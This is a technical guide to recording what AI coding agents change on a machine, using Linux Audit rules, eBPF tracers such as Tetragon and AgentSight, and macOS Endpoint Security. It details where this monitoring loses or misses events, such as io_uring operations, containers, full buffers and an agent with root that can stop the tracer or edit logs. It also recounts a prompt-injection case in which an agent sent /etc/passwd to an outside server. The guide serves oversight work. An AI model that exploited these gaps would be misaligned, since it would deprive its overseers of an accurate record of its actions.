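-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve,execveat -F auid=agent -F key=agent-exec
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/home/ana/project -F perm=wa -F auid=agent -F key=agent-file
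-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/home/agent -F perm=wa -F auid=agent -F key=agent-file
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S connect -F saddr_fam=2 -F auid=agent -F key=agent-net
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S connect -F saddr_fam=10 -F auid=agent -F key=agent-net
```

The first two lines control what happens under load. The others use these fields, which Ubuntu's manual page for the `auditctl` command documents:

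| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `-a always,exit` | Adds a rule to the list that the kernel checks when a call returns, and logs every match |
| `arch=b64` | Applies the rule to 64-bit system calls |
| `-S` | Names the system calls to match |
| `dir` | Limits the rule to a directory and everything below it |
| `perm=wa` | Selects calls that write to a file (`w`) or change its attributes (`a`) |
| `saddr_fam` | Selects the address type: 2 for IPv4, 10 for IPv6 |
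| `auid` | Limits the rule to processes with this login ID |
| `key` | Adds a label to the records for searching |

All the fields in a rule have to match, so each directory and each address type needs its own rule. 32-bit programs use different system call numbers, so covering them requires a second copy of each rule with `arch=b32`. The rules don't filter by success because `curl` starts a connection without waiting for it to complete. The kernel then returns the "in progress" error code, and Audit logs the call as failed even if the upload in effect 6 succeeds.

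`perm=w` selects calls such as `rename` and `unlink`, and any `open` that requests write access. It excludes the `write` call itself, which would flood the log. As in `try`'s tracing mode, the log therefore records that a program opened a file for writing but not whether it wrote anything.

`auditctl -R` loads the file, which must belong to root and be unreadable to other users. Ubuntu warns that many systems come with a rule, `-a never,task`, that exempts every new process from auditing. If that rule is active, the agent's session produces none of the records the file's rules should create. The recorder should check for it before each session with `auditctl -l`, which lists the active rules.

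### Giving the agent its own login

The login ID in the `auid` field is separate from the user ID that determines a process's permissions. Linux sets the login ID and a session number when someone logs in. Child processes inherit both, and neither changes if a process switches to another user. If the agent runs `sudo apt install`, the records show `uid=0`, for root, along with the agent's `auid`. A child process also keeps its `auid` if its parent exits first.

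The harness has to start from a real login, for example over `ssh agent@localhost`. Running it with `sudo -u agent` isn't enough, because `sudo` normally keeps the caller's login ID. Someone who wants the agent to use their own account can open a separate login session, read its number from `/proc/self/sessionid` and filter on `sessionid` instead. The session number also distinguishes two agents that share an account.

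The log also contains the harness's own activity, including its connections to the model. To isolate one tool call, the recorder can find the `execve` event that started the command and follow the process IDs from there.

A process with root's audit privileges can change its own login ID. The `--loginuid-immutable` option prevents this, though according to Ubuntu it can cause problems in some containers.

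### Reading one event

A single system call usually produces several records. For effect 1, the file rule logs three calls: the one that creates the temporary file, the one that sets its permissions, and the rename. Here is the event for the rename, without some of the ownership and permission fields:

```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1791371652.418:5127): arch=c000003e syscall=82 success=yes exit=0 items=5 ppid=4305 pid=4312 auid=1002 uid=1002 ses=17 comm="sed" exe="/usr/bin/sed" key="agent-file"
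type=CWD msg=audit(1791371652.418:5127): cwd="/home/ana/project"
type=PATH msg=audit(1791371652.418:5127): item=0 name="./" inode=262145 dev=08:01 nametype=PARENT
type=PATH msg=audit(1791371652.418:5127): item=1 name="/home/ana/project" inode=262145 dev=08:01 nametype=PARENT
type=PATH msg=audit(1791371652.418:5127): item=2 name="./sedXq3T9a" inode=262310 dev=08:01 nametype=DELETE
type=PATH msg=audit(1791371652.418:5127): item=3 name="app.conf" inode=262201 dev=08:01 nametype=DELETE
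type=PATH msg=audit(1791371652.418:5127): item=4 name="app.conf" inode=262310 dev=08:01 nametype=CREATE
type=PROCTITLE msg=audit(1791371652.418:5127): proctitle=736564002D6900732F64656275673D66616C73652F64656275673D747275652F006170702E636F6E66
```

The records belong together because they share a timestamp and a serial number, 5127. The recorder can decode them as follows:

1. In the SYSCALL record, call 82 on this architecture is `rename`, and it succeeded. Process 4312 made it while running `sed` in login session 17.
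2. The CWD record gives the working directory. Joining it to the relative name `app.conf` produces `/home/ana/project/app.conf`.
3. Items 2 and 4 have the same inode, 262310, so the temporary file took the name `app.conf`.
4. Item 3 shows that the name previously belonged to inode 262201. The call therefore replaced an existing file instead of creating a new one.
5. The PROCTITLE record contains the command line in hexadecimal, with a zero byte between arguments. It decodes to `sed -i s/debug=false/debug=true/ app.conf`.

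The command `ausearch --start today -a 5127 -i` finds today's event 5127 and translates its numbers and hexadecimal text into readable form. The kernel cuts the PROCTITLE record off at 128 bytes, and a program can overwrite its own command line in memory, so it is safer to use the separate record in the `execve` event that contains the full arguments.

Joining the working directory to the name doesn't always give the right path. In effect 2, `rm -r` opens `scratch/` and then deletes `notes.md` relative to that open directory, but the CWD record still contains `/home/ana/project`. The recorder has to identify the directory from the inode and device numbers in the PARENT record. Other calls, such as `fchmod`, take only a file descriptor, and their PATH record has an inode but no name.

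### What happens under load

Four settings determine what the kernel does when records arrive faster than auditd can write them:

| Setting | Kernel default | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `-b` | 64 | Number of records the backlog can hold |
| `--backlog_wait_time` | 60 seconds | How long a process waits for space in a full backlog |
| `-r` | 0 (no limit) | Records per second above which the kernel drops records |
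| `-f` | 1 | Reaction to a failure such as lost records: 0 for none, 1 for a message in the kernel log, 2 for a kernel panic |

Creating one file produces at least five records, so the default backlog of 64 can hold the records for about 12 new files. A limit of 8,192 can hold the records for about 1,600. The test program from the `try` benchmarks created roughly 2,100 files per second, which would produce at least 10,500 records per second. At that rate, if auditd wrote 8,000 records per second, a backlog of 8,192 would fill in a little over three seconds.

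At that point inotify would start dropping events. Audit first makes the processes generating records wait, so an install slows down to the speed of auditd. The kernel drops a record only if the wait times out. Setting the wait time to zero avoids the delay but loses more records.

Ubuntu's page suggests that secure environments will probably want failure mode 2, which halts the machine rather than let it run unrecorded. With that setting, one large install could crash a developer's computer.

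The kernel counts lost records. The recorder should reset the counters before a session and read them afterwards:

```bash
sudo auditctl --reset-lost
sudo auditctl --reset_backlog_wait_time_actual
# run the session, then:
sudo auditctl -s
```

The relevant lines of the output might be:

```
pid 812
backlog_limit 8192
lost 0
backlog 0
backlog_wait_time_actual 412
```

`lost 0` means the kernel discarded no records. A `backlog` above zero means records are still waiting for auditd to read them, so the recorder should wait before copying the log. A `pid` of 0 means auditd isn't running. The last line shows that processes had to wait for space, which is a reason to raise the backlog limit.

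The lost counter covers the whole machine and doesn't show which records are missing or when they were lost. It counts records rather than events, and the rename above could lose only its CWD record. Reading the counter after every tool call at least narrows the time of a loss to one call.

The counter also doesn't cover records that auditd later deletes. Under its usual defaults, auditd keeps five 8 MB log files and overwrites the oldest. At about 1 KB per event, an install that creates 20,000 files produces 20 MB of log from the file creations alone. Two such installs could overwrite the start of the session, so the recorder should copy the log regularly or raise the limits.

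### Operations submitted through io_uring

Unlike `strace`, Audit can log the individual operations that programs submit through the io_uring queue. It has done so since Linux 5.16, according to Phoronix's *SELinux/LSM/Smack Controls + Auditing For IO_uring Comes With Linux 5.16*.

Moore, in *audit,io_uring,io-wq*, the patch that added this, introduced a record type named URINGOP and a flag that exempts individual operations from auditing. A copy of the Linux kernel's table of operations from 2026 has this division:

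| Can be logged | Exempt |
|---|---|
| Open, close, rename, delete, create directory, link, truncate | Read, write, splice |
| Connect, accept, bind, listen, `sendmsg`, `recvmsg` | Create socket, `send`, `recv` |

The division resembles the one for ordinary system calls, where a file rule logs the `open` but not the writes that follow. In June 2026, Robaina (2026), in *Re: [PATCH] io_uring, audit* exempted one more operation from auditing, a newer way of receiving network data. The Linux kernel's change history for the table, *kernel/linux.git/io_uring/opdef.c, branch v7.2-rc6* (2026), lists no later change to auditing.

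The rules above probably miss most of these operations. Their `arch` and `perm` fields describe a system call, and an io_uring operation often runs in a separate worker thread without one. Grubb (2023), in *audit.rules(7)*, gives io_uring its own rule list, which doesn't accept an `arch` field. A suitable rule is:

```
-a always,io_uring -S openat,openat2,renameat,unlinkat,connect -F key=agent-uring
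```

This logs io_uring operations by every program on the machine, so the recorder has to pick out the agent's afterwards. In Moore's patch, the URINGOP record contains the process number and user ID but not the login ID or session number. Briggs (2021), in *[PATCH v4 2/8] audit,io_uring,io-wq* objected in his review that the record should identify the process that started the operation. He also found that the log-reading software had filled in the missing login ID as `root`. If the agent has a separate account, the user ID is enough to identify its operations unless it has used `sudo`.

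These records may also be easier to lose. Moore's code requests memory for the URINGOP record in a mode that doesn't allow waiting, so the kernel probably drops the record immediately if the backlog is full.

### Gaps in the record

Like the other event logs, Audit doesn't keep file contents, so undoing effect 1 still requires a snapshot or an overlay.

A `dir` rule fails to load if its directory doesn't exist, and `auditctl` then skips the rest of the rules file unless the `-c` option is set. If the agent deletes a watched directory and creates it again, the kernel removes the rule and the new directory is not watched. The kernel logs that removal as a CONFIG_CHANGE record, which the recorder should treat as the start of a gap in the record of activity.

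The rule also does not cross mount points. If a second disk is attached at `/home/ana/project/data`, changes there are not recorded unless the administrator adds the disk with the `-q` option.

The example rules don't cover the temporary file in effect 3 or the global npm directory in effect 4, which each need another `dir` rule. Removing `dir` would cover the whole filesystem, but the kernel would then check the rule on many more calls. Ubuntu's page warns that each system-call rule slows every program on the system a little, and recommends limiting rules to particular files where possible.

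Containers are harder to cover. Houssel and colleagues point out that Audit is older than containers and doesn't record which container a process belongs to. In effect 7, the container's processes descend from the Docker daemon, which wasn't started from a login session, so they have no login ID and the agent's rules don't match them. A second rule for the project directory with `auid=unset` should catch the write, but it would also log changes made there by any other system service. The record would show the container's path, `/work/out.txt`, so the recorder would have to match the inode to find the file on the host.

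Audit handles effect 8 better. On common distributions, the cron daemon sets the login ID to that of the schedule's owner before it runs a job. Audit therefore records the change made to `notes.txt` an hour later with the agent's `auid` and a new session number, provided the rules are still loaded.

### Audit on managed machines

Most Linux distributions preinstall Audit or offer it as a standard package, and many companies already have rules for it and collect its logs centrally. An administrator can often cover agents by adding a few lines to an existing policy, whereas an eBPF-based collector is usually another piece of privileged software to approve and maintain. The kernel also logs logins and logouts without any rule, so the log contains the start and end of the agent's session.

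The kernel acts on the first rule that matches, so existing rules can interfere with the new ones. If the company already logs every `execve`, the agent's commands may carry the company's key instead of `agent-exec`. Searching by login ID with `ausearch --loginuid agent` finds them under either key. An earlier `never` rule can suppress the agent's records.

On some machines the administrator has locked the audit rules with `-e 2`. The kernel then rejects and logs any attempt to change them, even by root, until the next reboot. New rules for the agent can't take effect until that reboot, but an agent with `sudo` can't delete them afterwards. It could still stop auditd or edit the log file, so the records are safer on another machine.

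Audit is better suited to monitoring selected directories and a limited number of events than to recording everything continuously. Houssel and colleagues note that its designers intended it for targeted audits. In their tests, SPADE, a research system that uses auditd, lost most of the expected records.

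## Recording agent activity with eBPF tracers

eBPF lets a recorder load a small program into a running Linux kernel, which runs the program whenever a chosen event occurs. The program can check whether the event belongs to the agent and pass on only the details the recorder needs. This avoids two limits of Linux Audit, whose record formats are fixed and whose rules can't select the processes of one cgroup. Three general security tools, Tetragon, Falco and Tracee, use eBPF this way, and so does AgentSight, a tool made for AI agents.

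### How an eBPF program records an event

The main part of a program that records every attempt to open a file could look like this, with `events` defined elsewhere as a ring buffer:

```c
struct event { u32 pid; u64 cgroup; char path[256]; };
u64 lost;

SEC("tracepoint/syscalls/sys_enter_openat")
int on_open(struct trace_event_raw_sys_enter *ctx)
{
    struct event *e = bpf_ringbuf_reserve(&events, sizeof(*e), 0);
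    if (!e) { __sync_fetch_and_add(&lost, 1); return 0; }
    e->pid = bpf_get_current_pid_tgid() >> 32;
    e->cgroup = bpf_get_current_cgroup_id();
    bpf_probe_read_user_str(e->path, sizeof(e->path), (void *)ctx->args[1]);
    bpf_ringbuf_submit(e, 0);
    return 0;
}
```

It goes from source code to a recorded event in five steps:

1. The Clang compiler turns the C code into bytecode, instructions for a simple virtual processor.
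2. A loader passes the bytecode to the kernel with the `bpf` system call. A part of the kernel called the verifier follows the possible paths through the program. It rejects the program unless it can establish that every path ends and uses only permitted memory. Reserving space in the buffer can fail, for example, so the verifier would reject this program without the `if (!e)` check.
3. The kernel normally translates the bytecode into machine code. The loader then attaches the program to an event, here the start of every `openat` call.
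4. When `sed` calls `openat`, the kernel runs the program before it carries out the call. The program reserves space in the ring buffer, fills in the process number, cgroup and path, and submits the event.
5. The recorder, an ordinary process, reads the event from the buffer, which it shares with the kernel. This frees the space for later events.

If the ring buffer is full, the event is lost and `sed` keeps running, because this program, unlike ptrace and Audit, can't make a process wait for the recorder. The kernel doesn't count events lost from a ring buffer, so the program adds to its own counter, `lost`, which the recorder has to check. The ring buffer was added in Linux 5.8. Tracers for older kernels use a separate buffer for each processor, and the kernel reports losses from those.

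### What each attachment point provides

Houssel and colleagues compare the main places where a recorder can attach a program:

| Attachment point | When the program runs | What it can read | Linux version |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-call tracepoint | At the start or end of a system call | Arguments at the start, result at the end | 4.7 |
| kprobe | At the start or end of almost any kernel function | The function's arguments or result | 4.1 |
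| fentry and fexit | As for a kprobe, with less overhead | As for a kprobe | 5.5 |
| LSM hook | When security modules allow or refuse an operation | The file, directory entry or socket involved | 5.7 |

LSM stands for Linux Security Modules, the interface that SELinux and AppArmor use to enforce their access rules.

In effect 1, `sed` renames its temporary file to `app.conf`. An eBPF program at the start of the `rename` call receives the addresses of two strings, `./sedXq3T9a` and `app.conf`. The rename hasn't happened yet and may fail, so the recorder needs a second program at the end of the call to get the result.

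The strings are also in `sed`'s own memory, so another thread can change them, as under ptrace. This race affects many calls. Houssel and colleagues count 407 system calls in Linux 6.14, and 282 of them take at least one address in the program's memory. Of those 282, 96 take an address that leads to a file name or file handle, and eight take one that leads to a network address.

An LSM hook runs later, after the kernel has copied the path and found the objects it refers to. The program receives the directory entries for the rename, so changing the path strings at that point has no effect. If the eBPF program comes last in the chain of security modules, it runs only for operations that the other modules have allowed. Houssel and colleagues therefore consider one LSM program enough to record both an operation and the decision on it. But an allowed rename can still fail, for example because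 the disk is full, so recording completed changes also requires the operation's result.

LSM hooks don't cover everything. Researchers found that Linux 4.3 had no hooks on some paths that move data between programs, such as pipes and repeated messages on a socket. Kernel developers have since added some of the missing hooks. A hook also doesn't show which system call triggered it.

kprobes reach more of the kernel but depend on internal functions that can change between versions. For example, Tetragon's release notes for version 1.7 mention a compatibility problem on Linux 6.2 and later with `security_path_truncate`, a function that policies hook to detect shortened files.

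Operations submitted through io_uring can be absent from a tracer that watches only system calls.

A recorder can limit events to the agent's cgroup in three ways. From Linux 6.0, it can attach an LSM program to the cgroup, so the kernel doesn't run the program for other processes. With the other attachment points, the program has to compare the process's cgroup number with the agent's each time it runs. It should check the parent cgroups too, because a command can create a child cgroup with a different number. The recorder can also collect everything and filter it afterwards, which had the highest overhead in Houssel and colleagues' tests.

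### Tetragon

Tetragon comes from the Cilium networking project and mainly targets Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, but it also works on a single Linux computer. According to its *Use Cases*, Tetragon records only process starts and exits by default. For the test script, the default log would include `sed`, `rm`, `npm` and `curl` with their arguments, but not the files they changed.

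Each Tetragon event contains an `exec_id` for the process and a `parent_exec_id` for its parent. An `exec_id` encodes the machine's name, a start time and the process number. In an example from Tetragon's *Concepts*, bash replaces itself with `curl`, so both programs have process number 52699, but their `exec_id` values differ and the log still shows which came first. A recorder can follow the parent IDs back to the harness even if a process in between has exited, provided the log goes back far enough. Tetragon's *Reference* lists an option, off by default, that adds all known ancestors to each event.

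To record file access, the user writes a tracing policy, a YAML file that names kernel functions and the conditions for reporting calls to them. The example in Tetragon's *Filename access* uses one hook for reads and writes, one for memory mappings and one for truncation. The mapping hook shows that a program mapped a file, but not what it later wrote there. Isovalent, the company that created Tetragon, warns against using the read and write hook without a filter, because it would then produce an event for every file access on the system.

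By default, Tetragon's ring buffer has about 64 KB for each processor, which would hold roughly 130 events of 500 bytes each. Tetragon would start losing events if it stopped reading for about 60 ms while the `try` test program ran at 2,100 files per second, assuming one write per file and all writes on one processor. Tetragon counts events lost from the ring buffer and from the queue behind it, but the user has to turn on the metrics server to read the counts.

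### A policy for file writes and connections

Tetragon's documented filters include process trees, namespaces and containers, but don't appear to include plain cgroups, so the example below uses the cgroup namespace instead. Docker normally gives each container its own cgroup and, on current systems, its own cgroup namespace. If the harness runs in a container as process 4100, `sudo readlink /proc/4100/ns/cgroup` prints the namespace's number, for example `cgroup:[4026532771]`.

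```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v1alpha1
kind: TracingPolicy
metadata:
  name: "agent-effects"
spec:
  kprobes:
  - call: "security_file_permission"
    syscall: false
    args:
    - index: 0
      type: "file"
    - index: 1
      type: "int"
    selectors:
    - matchNamespaces:
      - namespace: Cgroup
        operator: In
        values: ["4026532771"]
      matchArgs:
      - index: 1
        operator: "Equal"
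        values: ["2"]          # 2 means write
  - call: "tcp_connect"
    syscall: false
    args:
    - index: 0
      type: "sock"
    selectors:
    - matchNamespaces:
      - namespace: Cgroup
        operator: In
        values: ["4026532771"]
```

The file hook follows a sample policy in Tetragon's documentation, and the connection hook follows one in iximiuz Labs' *Exploring Tetragon*. This command loads the policy, writes the events to a file and turns on the loss counters:

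```bash
sudo tetragon --tracing-policy agent-effects.yaml \
  --export-filename /var/log/tetragon/tetragon.log \
  --metrics-server :2112
```

For the test script, the log would include the write to the temporary file in effect 3, the files that npm and its install script wrote in effects 4 and 5, and the address that `curl` contacted in effect 6. For effect 1, it would contain only the write to `sedXq3T9a`, because a rename isn't a write. Effect 2 would appear only as the start of an `rm` process. A fuller policy needs hooks for renames and deletions, and one for UDP because most DNS lookups don't call `tcp_connect`.

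The policy misses the write in effect 7, which happens in another container's namespace. Tetragon 1.7 can at least record the Docker client's request. On Linux 5.11 or later, a policy on `security_socket_connect` reports the path of a local socket such as `docker.sock`.

### Falco and Tracee

Falco, the monitor behind Prempti, mainly applies its rules to system calls collected from the kernel and prints an alert when a rule matches. The default rules describe suspicious behaviour, such as opening a shell in a container or reading a password file, so they don't match an ordinary edit to `app.conf`.

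A Falco rule for file changes might have the condition `evt.is_open_write=true and fd.name startswith /home/ana/project`. Like an Audit file rule, it reports when a file is opened for writing, not the writes themselves. Falco keeps a table of running processes, so adding `proc.aname=claude` limits the rule to processes with an ancestor named `claude`. This match can fail if a process between `claude` and the one opening the file has exited.

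When Falco's buffers are full, it drops events and counts the dropped ones. In its usual configuration, it warns only when it drops more than 10% of events in one second. A recorder that relied on the warnings would treat a session with steady losses of 5% as complete, so it should read the counters instead.

Aqua Security's Tracee has a large set of predefined events and reports those that the user or a policy selects. Its usual policy on Kubernetes selects signs of an attack. To record file access, a user can select `security_file_open`, an event based on an LSM hook, and filter it by path. According to Houssel and colleagues, Tracee can also filter inside the kernel by process, user, container or cgroup, so it would suit the cgroup example above better than Tetragon.

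Tracee's events identify the parent process, and an optional process tree tracks earlier ancestors. Like Falco, Tracee loses events when its buffers fill, and it logs how many it lost. It can also save copies of the data that programs write to chosen files. This preserves the content of a temporary file such as the one in effect 3, but not the old content of a file that a program overwrites or deletes.

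Falco and Tracee are both open to the race described above. Houssel and colleagues found that 30 of the 41 system calls in Falco's attack signatures, and 14 of the 19 in Tracee's, take an address in the program's memory.

### Turning an alerting tool into a recorder

All three tools were built to help operators find a few suspicious events among millions of ordinary ones. For that purpose, ignoring routine writes saves storage and attention, and losing one seldom matters. In a record of an agent's activity, however, a routine write may be the one that caused the damage, because putting the wrong value in a config file takes the same system calls as putting in the right one.

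Several of Tetragon's defaults therefore need changing:

| Default | Consequence for the record | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No tracing policy | No file changes or connections | Load a policy for both |
| The Kubernetes package leaves events from outside containers out of the log file | Nothing from an agent that runs directly on the machine | Edit the deny list |
| Log files of 10 MB, with five old ones kept | A large install can overwrite the start of the session | Copy the files or raise the limits |
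| Metrics server off | No warning of lost events | Turn it on and read the counters before and after |

An event with details of both the process and its parent can take about 2 KB, so six 10 MB files hold around 30,000 events. An npm install that writes 20,000 files could fill two-thirds of that space.

Some optional settings also remove events. A Tetragon policy can limit how often it reports a repeated action, but Tetragon compares only the first 40 bytes of each argument to decide what counts as a repeat, so different files deep in the same directory may look identical. Falco by default applies only the first rule that matches an event, so a catch-all rule for file writes may miss some writes.

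### How AgentSight joins model traffic to effects

None of these tools records why an agent ran a command. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tracer that records the agent's exchanges with its model alongside its commands' effects.

Agents normally encrypt their model traffic with TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to `SSL_read` and `SSL_write`, the functions that many TLS libraries use to receive and send data. At those points the text isn't encrypted, so AgentSight can copy it without a proxy or any change to the agent. Models often send replies in small pieces, which AgentSight reassembles.

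A second eBPF program records process starts and system calls such as `openat2`, `connect` and `execve`. It tracks the agent's child processes in the kernel and discards events from unrelated programs.

AgentSight then uses three signals to link a model reply to its effects:

- **Ancestry:** the process descends from the agent.
- **Timing:** the event follows the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
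- **Matching arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in a system call.

Suppose the model's reply contains `bash setup.sh`, and a moment later the harness starts a process with those arguments. The timing and matching arguments link the process to the reply. The edit to `~/.bashrc` in effect 5 comes later, and the reply doesn't mention that file, but the edit can still be linked to the reply because the shell that made it descends from the same process.

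The links are less certain in other cases. If the user takes ten seconds to approve a command, the command falls outside the time window. If two commands run at once, both descend from the agent and may follow the same reply. Zheng and colleagues write that the three signals together establish cause definitively, but they didn't measure how often a link was wrong.

Finally, AgentSight sends the combined log to a second language model, which looks for security problems and explains them in ordinary language.

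### Evaluation of AgentSight

Zheng and colleagues measured the overhead with Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compile a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The paper's claim of less than 3% overhead refers to the average, 2.9%. Model response times vary from run to run, and the paper does not report by how much. With three runs each, a difference of about one second in the code-writing task could be chance. Still, the results make a large slowdown unlikely for such tasks.

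In the first of three case studies testing AgentSight, an agent had to build a C project whose README linked to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent `/etc/passwd` to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. From these, a second model reported a likely attack, because sending that file had nothing to do with the build.

In the second case, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments, and AgentSight's analysis identified the loop. In the third, six agents worked on one repository. The log of 3,153 merged events showed the agents waiting for each other and retrying when another agent had locked a file.

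These cases show that the combined log contains enough information to explain some failures. But they don't establish how reliable the second model is, because the researchers don't report how often it flags harmless sessions by mistake.

### The released version

eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, the page for version 1.0.29, describes a broader monitoring tool. `sudo agentsight record -- claude` runs Claude Code under observation and saves the session to an SQLite database. The probes have root privileges, while the agent runs as the normal user. `agentsight report audit --json` then lists the processes started, files opened and model requests made. Other commands show live activity, count tokens or display the prompts.

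Claude Code and Node.js programs such as Gemini CLI contain their own copy of the TLS library, so probes on the system's copy capture none of their traffic. AgentSight's `record` command looks for the library code inside the agent's program. This doesn't work for the Cursor editor, so AgentSight reads Cursor's session files instead.

It also relies on session files on macOS and Windows, and on Linux when its live view, `top`, runs without root access. The information then comes from the agent's own logs, possibly with a list of running processes, so it isn't an independent record of what the commands changed. The database needs protection because it can contain prompts, file paths and request headers.

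The page gives the overhead as less than 3% of CPU time, but the paper measured how long the tasks took.

### Where eBPF is unavailable

By default, only privileged users can load tracing programs, so an employee without root access on a company laptop can't use any of these tools for kernel tracing. An agent with root access can stop the tracer. Tetragon has an option that keeps its policies active after its main process ends, so it can still block operations, but it records no events during that time.

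Old kernels lack some attachment points. LSM programs need Linux 5.7 or later, and the administrator must include `bpf` in the list of active security modules. `cat /sys/kernel/security/lsm` prints that list, and changing it requires a restart. Tetragon can often attach a kprobe to the corresponding kernel function instead, as in the example policy. eunomia-bpf lists Linux 4.1 as AgentSight's minimum and recommends 5.0, but the ring buffer AgentSight uses in the paper usually requires 5.8.

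Many hosted coding agents run in containers on a provider's machines. A container shares the host's kernel, so loading an eBPF program there could expose other customers' activity, and providers generally don't allow it. Tetragon's Docker installation uses a privileged container with access to all the host's processes. Houssel and colleagues note that in restricted environments such as serverless containers, ptrace is the only way to capture system calls.

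## Recording agent activity on macOS and Windows

Many developers run coding agents on their own laptops, but `strace`, Linux Audit and the eBPF tracers don't run on macOS or Windows. macOS has Endpoint Security instead, and Windows has Event Tracing for Windows (ETW). Both identify the process that made a change, which FSEvents and the USN journal don't. Undoing a change still requires an earlier copy, such as an APFS snapshot.

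macOS does include DTrace, a tool that could trace system calls much as `strace` does. But System Integrity Protection (SIP), which limits what even root can do, blocks this use by default. In Apple's *Endpoint Security* forum, a developer who tried it on macOS 27.0.1 got only an error stating that no probes matched and SIP was on.

### Endpoint Security on macOS

Apple introduced Endpoint Security in macOS Catalina so that antivirus and similar products would no longer need their own kernel extensions. A program that uses it, called a client, subscribes to types of event and receives a message for each matching event. According to Apple's *es_message_t*, a message is either a notification of something that has already happened or a request for authorisation. The operation behind an authorisation request waits until the client allows or denies it. If the client doesn't respond by the deadline,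 macOS kills it by default.

Notifications are enough for a log, but authorisation requests would also give a recorder time to copy a file before `rm` deletes it. Apple's *es_event_type_t* lists authorisation events for opening, renaming, truncating and deleting files, but none for writing. To save a file's contents before a program overwrites them, the recorder would have to copy the file when the program opens it for writing.

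These notifications are the most useful for recording an agent:

| Event | What it shows |
|---|---|
| `fork`, `exec`, `exit` | The process tree, with each program's arguments |
| `create`, `write`, `truncate` | New files and changes to existing ones |
| `rename`, `unlink` | Moved, replaced and deleted files |
| `clone`, `copyfile`, `exchangedata` | Changes that programs can make without a `write` call |
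| `mmap` | A file mapped into memory, but not later changes made through the mapping |
| `uipc_connect` | A connection to a local socket, such as Docker's |

A `write` event does not include the data written. A developer in the same Apple forum reports that the event gives the file's size before the write, and that a `close` event can arrive before the matching `open`. To get the final size, a recorder should read it from the disk.

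The documented connection events cover only local sockets, so they miss the upload in effect 6. In *Building a Firewall ...via Endpoint Security!?*, Wardle (2026) found two undocumented event types in macOS 26.4 that cover outbound network connections. He subscribed to them and worked out their format from the raw bytes, with help from Claude. When he ran `curl google.com`, both messages contained curl's process ID, the host name and the IP address.

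Wardle believes another field identifies the program that asked the system's DNS service to make a lookup. In his `curl` example, however, that field contains the path of WebKit's networking process, so the field may be unreliable or he may be misreading it. Apple could also change the events without notice. Wardle tested them in LuLu, his free firewall, but decided not to release that version yet.

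### Permissions and eslogger

An ordinary Endpoint Security client must run as root and have Full Disk Access, a privacy permission that the user grants in System Settings. It also needs an entitlement, a right that Apple grants to a developer and that is included in the program's code signature. An Apple engineer, replying to sivan-rnd in *Endpoint Security entitlement for open-source behavioral monitoring tool*, explained that Apple grants the entitlement to a particular team, so anyone who builds a product from another team's source code has to apply separately. Developers can test without the entitlement by disabling System Integrity Protection (SIP), but the engineer advises against doing this on any Mac they care about.

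`eslogger`, a command that comes with macOS since Ventura, avoids the need for an entitlement of one's own. It still needs root, and the terminal application needs Full Disk Access. This command records the events in the table:

```bash
sudo eslogger fork exec exit create write truncate rename unlink \
  clone copyfile exchangedata mmap uipc_connect > /var/tmp/es.jsonl
```

Apple's *eslogger(1)* warns that the output format can change with any release. `eslogger` also leaves out events from its own process group, the set of processes that a shell runs together as one job. This prevents feedback loops when a user pipes the output to another program. But if a wrapper script starts both `eslogger` and the agent, they can end up in the same group, and `eslogger` then omits the agent's events. Starting them in separate terminal windows is safer.

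### Reading one event

The version of `sed` on macOS needs an empty argument after `-i`, so the first command of the test script becomes `sed -i '' 's/debug=false/debug=true/' app.conf`. A shortened event for its rename could look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T09:14:12.418Z",
  "seq_num": 57,
  "global_seq_num": 90214,
  "process": {
    "audit_token": {"pid": 4312, "pidversion": 9871},
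    "parent_audit_token": {"pid": 4305, "pidversion": 9864},
    "responsible_audit_token": {"pid": 812, "pidversion": 1630},
    "original_ppid": 4305,
    "executable": {"path": "/usr/bin/sed"}
  },
  "event": {"rename": {
    "source": {"path": "/Users/ana/project/.!4312!app.conf"},
    "destination": {"existing_file": {"path": "/Users/ana/project/app.conf"}}
  }}
}
```

The `rename` part contains both full paths, so the recorder doesn't have to track working directories as it does with `strace`. The field name `existing_file` shows that `sed` replaced a file instead of creating one.

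Apple's *es_process_t* documents the process fields. An audit token combines the process number with a version number to distinguish processes that have had the same number. The parent here is the shell that started `sed`. The responsible process is usually the application that macOS holds accountable for privacy permissions, in this case Terminal.

Gaps in the two sequence numbers show that messages were lost. `global_seq_num` counts all messages sent to this client, and `seq_num` counts those of one event type. If the next message had the global number 90218, three would be missing. In *EndpointSecurity and events dropping*, a developer cites Apple's explanation that the numbers are continuous unless the kernel generates more events than the client can handle. `eslogger` records every program on the Mac, and a gap doesn't show which process the missing events came from.

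### Following one session on macOS

Cybereason filters `eslogger` output by a program's signing identifier. That selects one program but not the processes it starts, so an agent's log needs a filter based on ancestry. After starting `eslogger`, the user can start the harness from a second terminal and save its process number:

```bash
sh -c 'echo $$ > /var/tmp/agent.pid; exec claude'
```

`exec` replaces the shell with Claude Code without changing the process number. When the session ends, this Python script selects the events from the harness and its descendants:

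```python
import json

root = int(open("/var/tmp/agent.pid").read())
tree = set()

def key(token):
    return token["pid"], token["pidversion"]

for line in open("/var/tmp/es.jsonl"):
    msg = json.loads(line)
    proc, event = msg["process"], msg["event"]
    me = key(proc["audit_token"])
    if me[0] == root or key(proc["parent_audit_token"]) in tree:
        tree.add(me)
    if me not in tree:
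        continue
    if "fork" in event:
        tree.add(key(event["fork"]["child"]["audit_token"]))
    if "exec" in event:
        tree.add(key(event["exec"]["target"]["audit_token"]))
    print(line, end="")
```

The script adds each child when its parent forks, so it can keep following the child after the parent exits. The `exec` line is necessary because a process gets a new version number when it loads a program.

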